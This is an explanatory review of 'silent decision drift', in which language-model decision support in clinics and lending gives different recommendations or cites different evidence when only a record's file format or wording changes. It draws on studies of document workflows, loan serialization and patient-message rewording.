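# Silent decision drift in language-model support for clinical and credit decisions

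## What is silent decision drift, and where could it matter?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers by continuing the text it receives. A hospital or a lender can use one for decision support, meaning software that recommends or ranks decisions that a person or an institution is meant to make, such as which patient a doctor sees first or whether an applicant gets a loan. Silent decision drift is a fault in which the software's recommendation changes although the facts of the case have not. Each answer is complete and plausible on its own, so the change can be seen only by comparing answers.

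In one example from *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, a study of file formats, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked a document-reading workflow built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict whether a credit-card client would default. The record came from a Taiwanese bank's data on 30,000 clients and described a 50-year-old married man whose account had been inactive for five months and who had paid late once in six months. When the record was a Markdown file (plain text with light marks for headings and lists), the workflow answered "yes", a high risk of default, with 80% confidence, and cited the payment delay and the revolving balance (debt carried over from month to month). When it was a JSON file, where every fact sits in a named field, the workflow answered "no", a low risk, with 95% confidence. It cited his age, gender and marital status, and now counted his payment record in his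 favour because there was "only one late payment".

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the man later defaulted, so their account does not settle which answer was right. The workflow should still have given the same answer for both files, because they are equivalent inputs, meaning versions of one case that carry the same decision-relevant facts and differ only in format, wording, order or irrelevant detail.

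Software testers call a rule of this sort a metamorphic relation: it states how outputs should relate when someone changes an input in a known way. Write *x* for the client's record, φ(*x*, *f*) for the file that presents it in format *f*, and *D* for the decision the workflow returns. The relation for two formats *f* and *g* is then

D(φ(x, f)) = D(φ(x, g)).

Such a test doesn't require known correct answers. This is very useful in lending, where a lender waits months to learn whether a client defaults and never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have defaulted.

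The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision differs between two specified versions of the input. It depends on which versions are compared and how many. If a study compares four formats and counts a case as flipped when any two produce different decisions, its rate will be at least as high as if it had compared only two of them, such as JSON and plain text, on the same data. One reversed decision is not enough to establish a rate.

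Both answers about the credit-card client contained a yes or no, a confidence figure and a list of evidence. An output is schema-valid if it has all the required fields and each field is of the permitted type. A program that checks for schema validity accepts either "yes" or "no", because it doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

### Three comparisons and two forms of silence

A report that a decision changed is incomplete unless it states what the two decisions were based on. The credit-card case compares equivalent inputs. But a document workflow parses a file, splits it and lays out the pieces as text before the model processes it, and it can do this differently for Markdown and JSON. The model may therefore receive rather different text about the same man.

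Decisions can also differ when exactly the same file is submitted twice, and the rate at which this happens is called the repeat-run baseline. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness. Operators can reduce that randomness to zero with a setting called temperature, but the answers are still not fully repeatable. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, ran every file three times, and still found records on which the runs differed. The baseline matters for the credit-card client because the published account gives one answer per format. If the Markdown file would have produced "no" on a second or third attempt, part of the reversal is due to chance rather than the format.

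The remaining comparison is between answers to the same input before and after a model update. Institutions commonly rent a model from a vendor and use it over a network connection (an API), so the vendor controls when the model changes. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about patient records with two OpenAI models, lists among its limitations that API behaviour may change across versions without notice. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, write that hospitals may not always know when a vendor has updated a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Neither paper measures how often an update changes a decision. To measure that, an institution would need to have kept old inputs and answers, then rerun the inputs on the updated model and compare the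 answers.

In the credit-card case, the decision changed while each answer looked sound, but drift can also be silent when the decision stays the same. Suppose the JSON file had also produced "high risk", and had cited the man's age and marital status in support. A log of decisions would show perfect agreement between the two formats, but the lender would have two quite different justifications for the same refusal, one of which it might be unable to defend to a regulator. A substantial change in the facts a model cites for its decision is evidence drift, whether or not the decision also changes. Zhang and colleagues use "silent violation" only for cases where the evidence changes but the decision does not. They detect these by sorting the cited facts into categories such as age or symptom and measuring how far the two sets overlap. The overlap measures the evidence a model cites, which may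 or may not be what produced the decision.

### Why this differs from data drift

People who run statistical models in hospitals and banks already use "drift" to mean something else. Kellogg and colleagues explain the older meaning with models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A developer trains such a model for one task on records from a limited group of patients, and the model always fits that group somewhat too closely. Its performance falls when the patients change over time or the hospital sells the model to another hospital. Everybody expects this, so hospitals monitor each model for it.

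Kellogg and colleagues argue that that expectation does not carry over neatly to language models, because they were not trained for a particular task in a particular population. The models' performance varies with the wording of the instructions, the age of their knowledge and the software around them. The paper proposes a new way of monitoring and reports no measurements. Still, it is useful to distinguish data drift from decision drift. Data drift takes place across many people, usually over months, whereas decision drift can happen to one borrower within a minute, without any change in the population of borrowers.

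The usual monitoring can therefore miss silent decision drift. If a bank tracks the average age, income and default rate of its applicants, switching its record exports from Markdown to JSON won't change those figures, because the applicants are the same people. Its approval rate will also stay the same if ten applicants lose approval because of the switch and ten others gain it.

### When a different answer is acceptable

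Not every change of answer is a fault. Sometimes the two versions of the input are not equivalent. "Crushing chest pain" and "some discomfort in the chest" are different complaints, and a triage tool that treats them alike has a worse problem than drift. Other cases are close enough that competent people disagree about them. Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, had its physicians review the software's recommendations. When one physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second reviewed the case, and most of the time the second disagreed with the first, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

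Missing facts have a similar effect. The credit-card client may well be an example, since five months without activity reveal little about how he pays his debts. A careful analyst could defend "high risk" or "low risk" on that record, or could decline to choose. But the workflow reported 80% confidence in one answer and 95% in its opposite, which is hard to defend. If the case was borderline, it should have reported low confidence or requested more information.

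Even when a case is borderline and either answer would be acceptable, the variation matters for equal treatment, safety and auditing. Two applicants with the same finances can receive different answers because their branches save files differently, a reason neither would accept. Testing a tool in one format does not show that it is safe in others, so a hospital that validated a triage tool on typed notes knows less than it thinks about how the tool performs on exported tables. An auditor who reruns a disputed decision from an archived copy may get the opposite result and be unable to tell whether the original decision was a mistake or the copy is in the wrong format.

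Human decision-makers are inconsistent too, as the Doctronic reviewers were. But one doctor's bad afternoon affects only that doctor's patients, while a quirk in how a workflow reads one type of file can affect every file of that type at every site that uses the workflow, possibly in the same direction. Consistency is of little use on its own, however, because a program that labels every client "low risk" has a flip rate of zero but can't tell clients apart.

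### What language models do in clinics

How much harm drift could do depends on what the models are used for, and most documented clinical use stops short of a decision. The broadest figures come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 and asked about AI of every kind, not just language models. In the survey, 81% reported awareness or use of AI. The cancer-care review *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites this number as the share of physicians who use AI in clinical practice, which slightly overstates use, because the 81% combines 72% who use at least one application with 9% who are unsure what their practice offers. The survey found that 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to summarise patients' charts, and 17%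 for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Scout, a chart-summary tool at Duke University's health system, searches a patient's electronic record and answers questions about it, with a citation for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months. The count comes from the institute that built the tool. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. In an earlier randomized trial it cut the time for a task by 37.6%, and a manual check of 187 of its claims found nothing fabricated.

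That is reassuring about invented facts, but it doesn't address drift. Two summaries of the same chart can both be free of invented facts and still lead with different ones, which could affect the decision of the doctor who reads them. The logs also contain 46,485 distinct user prompts. Many were no doubt different questions, but many were surely rewordings of the same few. Between May and July 2026, Duke also phased out the option to search a patient's entire record, which had accounted for 31.7% of tasks in May, and replaced it with a two-year window. A doctor who repeated a spring question in August could get a different answer for a good reason (older notes were out of range) or for a bad one, and would have trouble telling which.

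Some tools are more directly involved in clinical decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) examines AI Consult, which is meant to catch clinicians' errors during live visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the AMIE system held text conversations with real patients who had urgent complaints, while a physician supervised in real time. No conversation triggered a safety alert under the researchers' preset criteria. Evaluators judged AMIE's diagnoses and plans to be similar in overall quality to the primary care doctors', though the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. In both settings, a clinician stayed in charge of the patient.

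A flipped answer would do the most obvious damage in triage, the ranking of emergency patients by urgency, but the evidence there comes mostly from tests rather than use. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with the urgency levels that physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The best models matched the physicians in 61.7% of cases. The study used past records, so the models did not affect how long any patient waited. It is still closer to practice than most of the field. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) observe in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* that most earlier studies used simulated scenarios. All of this evidence concerns how often models agree with doctors, not how consistent a model's own answers are.

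Few of these systems have formal status as medical devices. *Blocking the Reflection*, a review of digital tools in mental health, found only one language-model system for individual clinical decisions with that status in the European Union in January 2026. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) reported in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* that the United States had none in March 2025. In their experiment, two popular general-purpose models readily produced the kind of decision support that a device would give, so doctors may be getting such advice even without an approved product.

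Evidence of AI that decides alone is thin, and nearly all of it comes from Utah, where the state can suspend its own rules for approved trials. Doctronic's chatbot checks a patient's history and prescription, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for the company. The chatbot was also not deciding alone. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* required a licensed practitioner to authorize every request in the first phase. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon.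 The 91% agreement rate also does not measure drift, because each physician judged one answer to one version of a patient's story.

Human review is set to shrink. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three further trials that Utah announced in October 2026, for prescription refills, acne treatment and pelvic-floor exercise plans. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician in the acne trial reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients get theirs straight from the software with a weekly review afterwards, and from then on a physician checks at least 10% once a month. This is the clearest case of a machine acting before any clinician looks, but it is weak evidence about language models deciding treatment. The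 software scores a scan of the patient's face and weighs the score against a medical history, which could be done without a language model.

### What they could do in lending

How language models are used in consumer lending is much less clear, and there is little evidence that they approve or refuse loans on their own. Zhang and colleagues write that document workflows in clinical and credit work are coming to include judgement, recommendation and even automated execution. Their credit test, however, uses a sample of 250 records from the Taiwanese data and has the model predict default, a task for which lenders have traditionally used statistical scoring models. The test shows what might go wrong if a lender replaced those models with a language model, but not whether any lender has done so.

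It is easier to imagine language models doing smaller jobs, and drift would look different in each. In document extraction, for example, a model reads payslips and bank statements and fills in fields such as monthly income or the number of missed payments. A conventional scoring model can then turn those fields into a score. If the extracted income changes with the layout of the payslip, the scoring model will produce a different score even though it is working correctly, and the wrong figure will look like an ordinary fact about the applicant.

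Before approving or refusing a loan, an underwriter reads a credit memo, which is a written summary of the applicant's finances. Evidence drift alone may harm the decision here. Two accurate memos about the same applicant can leave the underwriter with opposite impressions if one opens with the late payment and the other with five months without problems.

When a language model drafts the reasons for a refusal, someone or something else has already made the decision, so only the explanation can drift. A lender could refuse two people on identical grounds but send them letters that give different reasons, and each would then try to fix a different problem before applying again.

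## Does the file format of a record change the decision?

In tests, the file format often changes the decision. Zhang and colleagues sent 1,000 cases through commercial document workflows in four file formats. One case was the credit-card client whose predicted risk changed between Markdown and JSON. On average, at least two formats produced different decisions for 41.33% of cases. But that figure probably mixes two problems. Sometimes a model receives the same facts in a new layout and weighs them differently, and sometimes the software around the model seems not to deliver the facts at all. Fixing the fault requires knowing which problem caused it, and the published numbers allow a rough guess.

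### From file to answer

Zhang and colleagues divide a document workflow into four stages. First, the workflow receives the uploaded file, identifies its type, extracts the content and cuts it into chunks. Second, it organises the chunks into text for the model. Third, the model interprets the text, selects evidence and reaches a decision. Fourth, the workflow puts the decision into the required output fields.

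Before the model reads a record, its fields must be converted to text, and this step, called serialization, can differ by file type. A plain-text record may contain the line "Age: 50", and a JSON file also keeps each field's name beside its value. A CSV (comma-separated values) file, a simple kind of spreadsheet, puts the field names in the top row and the values in the rows below. If that layout reaches the model unchanged, the model has to match positions across two long rows to work out that 50 is an age.

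The four workflows in the study also convert files to text in different ways. OpenAI's (GPT-4o) opens files in a code interpreter, a sealed environment for running short programs. Anthropic's (Claude Haiku 4.5) and Google's (Gemini 2.0 Flash) accept files through the companies' own upload interfaces, and their servers parse the content and insert it into the conversation. Alibaba's (Qwen-Long) serializes the document before passing it to the model. Any of these methods could lose information. For example, a program might print only the start of each long cell, or a parser might separate the header row from the values. The model would then answer from an incomplete record, and the answer might show no sign of the missing information.

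In one case, the researchers asked the GPT-4o workflow which of two patients should receive care first. With a plain-text record, the workflow noted a leg fracture, found neither patient more urgent, and gave them equal priority. With a CSV file containing the same clinical details, it cited the patients' occupations ("odd jobs" and "employee") and put Patient A first. The study compares answers and does not establish at which stage the clinical details lost their influence.

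### Three rules and 48,000 runs

The 1,000 cases came from four sets, with 250 from each. MedQA consists of questions from US medical licensing exams. Construct, which the researchers assembled from public data, has demographic and healthcare fields. DiscrimEval, from Anthropic, contains decisions about people and is meant to reveal discrimination. The remaining cases were the Taiwanese credit-card records.

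For each case, a program stored the facts in one intermediate form and generated TXT, Markdown, JSON and CSV files from it without changing the wording. The instructions to the model also stayed the same. Four workflows processed each file three times, for a total of 48,000 runs (1,000 cases × 4 formats × 4 workflows × 3 repeats). The researchers left out Excel files because Google's workflow returned parsing errors for them. An error message is better than a silent change in the decision because the user notices it.

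Zhang and colleagues tested three metamorphic relations. The decision rule requires every pair of formats to produce the same decision. The evidence rule requires the facts cited under any two formats to overlap by at least a set amount. The stability rule requires that if the three runs of a case agree in one format, they also agree in every other format. A case also passes if its runs disagree in all four formats, so the rule detects formats that make a workflow less repeatable than other formats do, but doesn't measure its overall repeatability.

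Averaged over workflows and sets, 41.33% of cases broke the decision rule, 25.14% broke the evidence rule and 45.33% broke the stability rule. The credit-card records had the highest average rate of changed decisions, 61.77%. Results varied widely between workflows.

| Workflow, credit-card records | Decision rule broken | Evidence rule broken | Stability rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | 52.93% | 53.60% | 78.80% |
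| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 25.47% | 0.00% | 30.80% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 91.60% | 14.40% | 36.00% |
| Alibaba (Qwen-Long) | 77.07% | 46.40% | 84.40% |

Google's workflow gave conflicting decisions across the four formats on 91.60% of records. Deciding by coin toss would produce conflicts on 87.5%, since four tosses all match one time in eight. Yet the workflow was among the more stable ones when it read the same file again. The most likely explanation is that some formats make it more likely to answer "yes" and others "no". The paper gives accuracy only for MedQA and Construct, so the credit results show that the formats disagree but not which of them predicts default best.

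Any disagreement among the four formats breaks the decision rule, so one bad format can make the rate very high. For MedQA and Construct, the paper also compares each format with plain text. Those rates are more useful to an institution that handles only one or two formats.

| Workflow and set | Markdown: flips | JSON: flips | CSV: flips | CSV: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, MedQA | 1.87% | 3.33% | 65.70% | −52.34 |
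| Anthropic, MedQA | 4.54% | 10.71% | 74.27% | −25.20 |
| Google, MedQA | 2.43% | 6.72% | 14.15% | −1.21 |
| Alibaba, MedQA | 6.68% | 33.24% | 20.05% | +1.60 |
| OpenAI, Construct | 2.14% | 9.21% | 29.78% | −28.76 |
| Anthropic, Construct | 23.63% | 14.42% | 22.86% | −11.63 |
| Google, Construct | 8.20% | 13.50% | 13.92% | −3.75 |
| Alibaba, Construct | 3.60% | 1.20% | 56.00% | −56.00 |

OpenAI's workflow broke the decision rule on 65.86% of the MedQA questions, almost all because of CSV files. Without them, the rate would have been at most about 5.2%, the sum of the Markdown and JSON flips, so a hospital that used this workflow and never uploaded a CSV file would have a much smaller problem. But JSON changed more of Alibaba's answers on MedQA than CSV did, and Markdown changed slightly more of Anthropic's answers on Construct.

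### How much do two lists of evidence overlap?

To test the evidence rule, Zhang and colleagues had each workflow list up to ten facts from the file in support of its decision. A program then sorted the facts into categories by keyword, so that "65-year-old male with fever and cough" became age, gender and symptom. The overlap between two sets of categories, *A* and *B*, is their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

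J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The score runs from 0, when the sets have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. In the study, a score below 0.3 counts as a violation.

The credit-card client is an example, although the categories here simplify the published account. Under Markdown, the workflow cited his payment record and balance. Under JSON, it cited his age, gender, marital status and payment record. The two lists share one of five categories, so the overlap is 1/5 = 0.2, which is a violation. If the Markdown answer had also mentioned his age, the lists would have shared two of the five categories, and the pair would have passed with an overlap of 0.4.

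A single extra item can therefore change the verdict, so the choice of threshold matters. Two experts examined 20 samples and found that 0.3 gave the fewest wrong classifications of the four thresholds they tried (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). That is some support for 0.3, but 20 samples are weak evidence about 12,000 groups of answers from such different tasks.

A bigger weakness is that the categories don't record how the workflow interpreted each fact. The Markdown answer treated the late payment as a warning sign and the JSON answer treated it as reassuring because there was "only one", yet both count as the same category. This may explain the strangest row in the credit results, where Anthropic's workflow changed its decision on a quarter of the records but never broke the evidence rule. It presumably cited the same kinds of facts each time and drew opposite conclusions from them.

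The decision also changed in 63.56% of evidence violations. The other 36.44% were silent violations, in which the decision stayed the same. Evidence violations occurred in 25.14% of all cases, so silent violations occurred in about 9% (0.3644 × 25.14%). The decision stayed the same in 59% of all cases, so if evidence and decisions changed independently, about 59% of evidence violations would be silent. The observed share is well below that, so the two kinds of change tend to occur together.

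The share of evidence violations that were silent, meaning the decision stayed the same, ranged from 11.11% on MedQA to 55.33% on DiscrimEval. A MedQA exam question has one right answer and usually a few decisive facts, so a workflow that cites different facts will often give a different answer too. DiscrimEval decisions can probably be justified in more ways. About 20% of DiscrimEval cases had a silent change of evidence, more than the 14.97% whose decision changed. Someone who checked only the decisions would have thought DiscrimEval was the least affected of the four sets.

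### Unread files or changed reasoning?

The largest CSV losses look more like failures to read the record than failures of reasoning, although the evidence is indirect. If CSV only changed how a workflow weighed the facts, most flips should occur in borderline cases, and some would correct errors while others introduced them. Alibaba's MedQA answers fit that pattern, since a fifth of them flipped under CSV and accuracy rose slightly. On Construct, however, the same workflow flipped on 56.00% of cases and lost 56.00 points of accuracy, so every flip must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. A missing column might explain this, but a small change in how the workflow weighed the facts would not.

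Anthropic's MedQA results under CSV resemble guessing. Accuracy fell from about 56% to about 31%, and 74.27% of answers differed from the plain-text ones. If each question has four options, random guesses would be right 25% of the time and would differ from an earlier answer 75% of the time. The lowest stability in the whole study also came from this workflow with CSV files, where only 11% of cases had the same answer in all three runs. (Three random guesses among four options agree about 6% of the time.)

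Tests without file uploads give some idea of how layout alone affects decisions. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) put 3,481 table rows directly into the request and had seven models classify them. Writing a row as a list, as sentences, as JSON or as a Markdown table, instead of a bare array of values, changed 12–21% of each model's decisions. The researchers also sent identical requests twice. Qwen3.8-27B changed 1.1% of its decisions on a repeat and 12–18% after a change of format. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which ran with more randomness, the figures were 13.3% and about 17.5%, so most of its changes could be chance. But GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a version that returns a probability for each option instead of text, never changed a decision on a repeat and still changed 17–18% with the format. So newer models still have the problem, and it can occur even when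 no file reader is at fault.

In this test, though, average scores stayed about level or rose when the researchers replaced the array with another format. Zhang, Ye and Zha explain this with the margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen option and the next best one. A new format shifts the margin slightly, so the decision flips only if the margin was already small. Such borderline decisions are right about as often as they are wrong, so the flips nearly cancel out.

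When the researchers removed the field names and left only the values, however, between 23% and 41% of decisions changed, and scores fell by 5 to 14 points. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, similarly found that a richer prompt reduced the number of examples a model needed only if it included both the real column names and a description of the task. A parser that lost the header row of a CSV file would therefore do real damage, all in one direction, as happened in several of the upload workflows.

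Intact CSV text is not especially hard for models to read. Zhang, Ye and Zha had models judge claims about tables, and switching to CSV changed only 4.3% of verdicts for both Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 points. *LTEM* (2026), which proposes a new table format for language models, compared six formats on questions about tables. Averaged over five models, the score for exactly correct answers was 0.808 with CSV and 0.812 with HTML. Given these small differences, the CSV format itself probably doesn't explain a loss of 56 points.

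These comparisons involve different models and easier-to-read tables, so they can't settle the matter. A direct test would give one model the same CSV content twice, once as an upload and once pasted into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues leave separating the effects of parsing, chunking and serialization to future work. They argue that the errors originate in document processing, because converting every file to one well-chosen format prevented most of them. But conversion would help whether the original format caused errors in the parser or in the model.

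For a hospital or lender that buys a complete workflow, a misread file is just as harmful as a change of reasoning. But the cause affects how well the results apply to other products. A vendor could quickly fix a faulty CSV reader, and the 41.33% average would no longer describe its workflow. The models are also several generations old, and the study covers only one version of each workflow.

The check that the files were equivalent was also small. Two experts compared 20 groups of files out of 1,000 and found the same content in every format. Even with no errors in those 20, up to about 14% of all the groups could contain errors, at the usual 95% confidence. The files came from one intermediate form, which makes random errors unlikely, but conversion can still introduce errors that are easy to overlook. *LLM4CKD* (2026), a paper on screening for kidney disease, describes how to present the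 same patient data as a list or as sentences. Its sample list contains "History of diabetes: No", while its sample sentences include "The patient has diabetes". The samples may describe different patients. But if a conversion program introduced such a contradiction, a changed answer would be correct, and a test would record it as drift.

The main study also gives two values for its most quoted number, the largest loss of accuracy, with 53.63% in the abstract and 56.00% in the body. The detailed results match the 56.00% figure, which is for Alibaba's workflow reading CSV files on Construct.

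### Loan applications as lists, sentences and code

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of serialization in lending. The researchers wrote each applicant's data straight into the prompt, so the study did not test file reading. They used loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States, with between 614 and 1,451 applicants per country, and tested ten open models. Eight were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and two were smaller models that their developers had trained on financial text.

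The formats included JSON, HTML, LaTeX (a typesetting code), a list with one field per line, and three formats closer to ordinary language. GReaT strings the fields together ("age is 32, sex is female"), Text puts each field in its own sentence, and LIFT uses a natural description, such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. They calculated F1 for each outcome and weighted the results by how common the outcome was.

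With JSON and no examples in the prompt, none of the ten models beat a simple logistic regression trained on the same data with default settings, and many gave nearly every applicant the same answer. The GReaT format raised one model slightly above the regression on the Ghana data, as did the list and sentence formats on the German data. The LIFT format gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama its best result on the Ghana data, but formats closer to natural language did not help consistently. Adding two to eight worked examples to the prompt improved performance by 4.9–59.6% relative to no examples, and the formats then differed only modestly.

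Two features of the design limit what these results can show about format. When a format turned field names into words, the researchers corrected misspelt names such as "xperience", so those versions were also easier to understand. The Ghanaian data record whether the bank granted the loan, but the prompt asked whether the applicant would repay it. The listed fields also include the ratio of the amount granted to the amount requested, which nearly reveals the bank's decision. F1 scores for Ghana therefore measure agreement with the bank's past decisions more than skill at judging credit.

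Azime and colleagues do not report flip rates, so the number of applicants whose answer depended on the format is unknown. It could be larger than the F1 differences suggest, because an F1 score can stay the same while different applicants get loans.

They also asked whether format affected men and women differently, using two measures. Statistical parity compares the two groups' approval rates. Equality of opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants whose true outcome was positive, and they report it as the difference between the groups, where 0 means no gap. According to the abstract, GReaT and LIFT tended to raise F1 but also to widen disparities. With eight examples in the prompt, the gap in equality of opportunity exceeded 0.10 for some formats in Ghana. In the US data, training Gemma to follow instructions made it fairer in some formats and less fair in others.

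These gaps call for caution because the measure is noisy. The study's baseline, a program that guessed at random without regard to gender, had a gap in equality of opportunity of 0.38 in Germany and 0.35 in the United States, while the largest gap for any language model with JSON was 0.17. The researchers tested on a fifth of each dataset, or roughly 120 to 290 applicants, and women were a minority of these. Differences of 0.10 between formats may well be due to chance. A gap of zero isn't necessarily good either, since a model that refuses every applicant would also have a gap of zero.

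Zhang and colleagues also found larger group differences under CSV, but their measure doesn't show how large those differences are. They take the gap between groups in one format, subtract the average gap across formats and divide by the standard deviation. If three formats show no gap and CSV shows some gap, the score is the same whether the CSV gap is one percentage point or fifty. With four formats, the score can't exceed 1.73, but the paper reports scores of up to 2.00. The measure can identify the format with the widest gap, but a lender would need the size of the gap to know whether anyone was worse off.

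### Health records and the size of the model

Hospitals often exchange records in FHIR, a standard that stores each item of a patient's history as structured data. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) tested whether the way software presents FHIR data affects medication reconciliation, which means working out which drugs a patient is currently taking. Pator gave five open models the records of 200 synthetic patients in four forms: raw JSON, a Markdown table, a clinical narrative and a timeline.

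The best format depended on the model. Models with up to 8 billion parameters generally did better with the narrative than with raw JSON, by as much as 19 F1 points for Mistral-7B. Llama-3.3-70B did better with raw JSON, reaching an average F1 of 0.9956. A hospital that chose the narrative format for a small model might therefore need to change formats if it switched to a larger one.

With every model and format, missed drugs were a bigger problem than invented ones. Omissions are hard for a clinician to catch because a list with one drug missing looks complete. Pator's results come from synthetic patients, and they measure accuracy, not how often the same patient's list changed between formats. They do suggest that large models can read structured health data very well when given all of it.

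## Do wording and irrelevant details change clinical recommendations?

Rewording a patient's message can change a language model's clinical advice even when the medical facts stay the same. In one test, rewording changed the advice about home care in 5 to 13% of cases, after subtracting changes due to chance, and the new advice was often to seek less care. The effect of wording is harder to judge than that of file format, because a doctor can learn something from a hesitant phrase. A changed answer is therefore a fault only if a good doctor would have ignored the new wording.

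### Typos, capitals and dramatic language

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, in *The Medium is the Message* (2025), altered patients' messages in nine ways and compared the models' advice before and after. The messages came from GPT-4-generated summaries of cancer patients, each paired with a patient's question, and from health questions on Reddit. After the researchers removed conditions that affect only one sex, 61 cases remained from the first source and 147 from the second. These add up to 208, but the paper also gives a total of 225. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every message three times.

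A simple program made five of the changes, such as adding typos or putting everything in lower case. The smaller Llama model made the other four, which swapped or removed the patient's gender or made the language uncertain or dramatic. The same Llama model then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or use other clinical resources.

The figures below, for advice about managing at home, are percentage points above the repeat-run baseline, which the researchers measured on the original messages.

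| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Less care where clinicians had advised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 |
| Uncertain language | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 |
| Gender markers removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.79 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
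| All lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 |
| All capitals | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 |

Some of these shifts may be defensible. A patient who sounds unsure about their symptoms gives a doctor less information, and a doctor might discount a dramatic account. The clinicians whose advice served as the standard had judged the original messages, not the dramatic rewrites. The small model that wrote those rewrites may have made the pain sound worse or vaguer, although the researchers checked its work by hand.

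The effect of lower case is much harder to defend, because capitalization has no bearing on an illness. Removing capital letters moved the advice towards home care by about 5 points, more than uncertain language did. Extra whitespace also moved it by 3.55 points. So at least part of the sensitivity to wording has nothing to do with what patients mean.

These shifts are the most likely to hurt someone, because a patient who wrongly stays at home may get treatment too late. Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the shifts. Improvements elsewhere must have offset the additional errors.

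Accuracy fell when the models diagnosed 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases, from a written description or in conversation with a simulated patient. Seven of the nine changes were applicable to these cases, and each lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Changes as different as exclamation marks and a swapped gender had oddly similar effects, so part of the loss may come from something else the altered runs had in common.

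### Anxious messages and neutral summaries

A newer model lost much less accuracy in a similar test. In a pilot for *Green Shielding* (2026), Li, Sanchez and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 diagnosis questions from the MedQA exam set, without the answer options. It got 59.9% right. Accuracy fell to 58.7% when they added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety, and to 59.6% when they instead rewrote the case in the first person.

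Average accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers changed. With the anxious sentence, 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, nearly as many as when the researchers deleted all the test results (14.6%). The two accuracy figures imply that about 7.4% of answers became wrong and 6.2% became right. Deleting the test results cut accuracy to 51.3% because most of those changes were from right to wrong. Some of the changes in both cases would have occurred even if the original questions had been repeated unaltered.

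A patient's guess had a larger effect. When the prompt included a belief that contradicted the model's usual answer, 31.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and accuracy fell to 49.2%. Patients often suggest a diagnosis, and a doctor should consider it, but a mistaken guess is a poor reason to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Patients' messages rarely contain all the necessary facts, whereas exam questions usually do. For their main experiment, Li and colleagues therefore used 2,697 real requests for a diagnosis from an online medical service. A language model rewrote each request as a neutral, third-person summary, and the summary's clinical facts were checked against the original. Five models then answered both versions.

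To score the answers, the researchers had three larger models propose diagnoses for each case and kept those that at least two of them named. Some were safety-critical, meaning dangerous conditions that a doctor would want to rule out. Every tested model named fewer of these conditions when given the neutral summaries.

| Model | Safety-critical diagnoses named, patient's words | Safety-critical diagnoses named, neutral summary | Average list length, patient's words | Average list length, neutral summary |
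|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32.6% | 26.6% | 4.53 | 3.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.3% | 25.3% | 7.48 | 3.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 28.5% | 4.62 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 33.3% | 26.2% | 4.63 | 3.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 24.9% | 4.73 | 3.55 |

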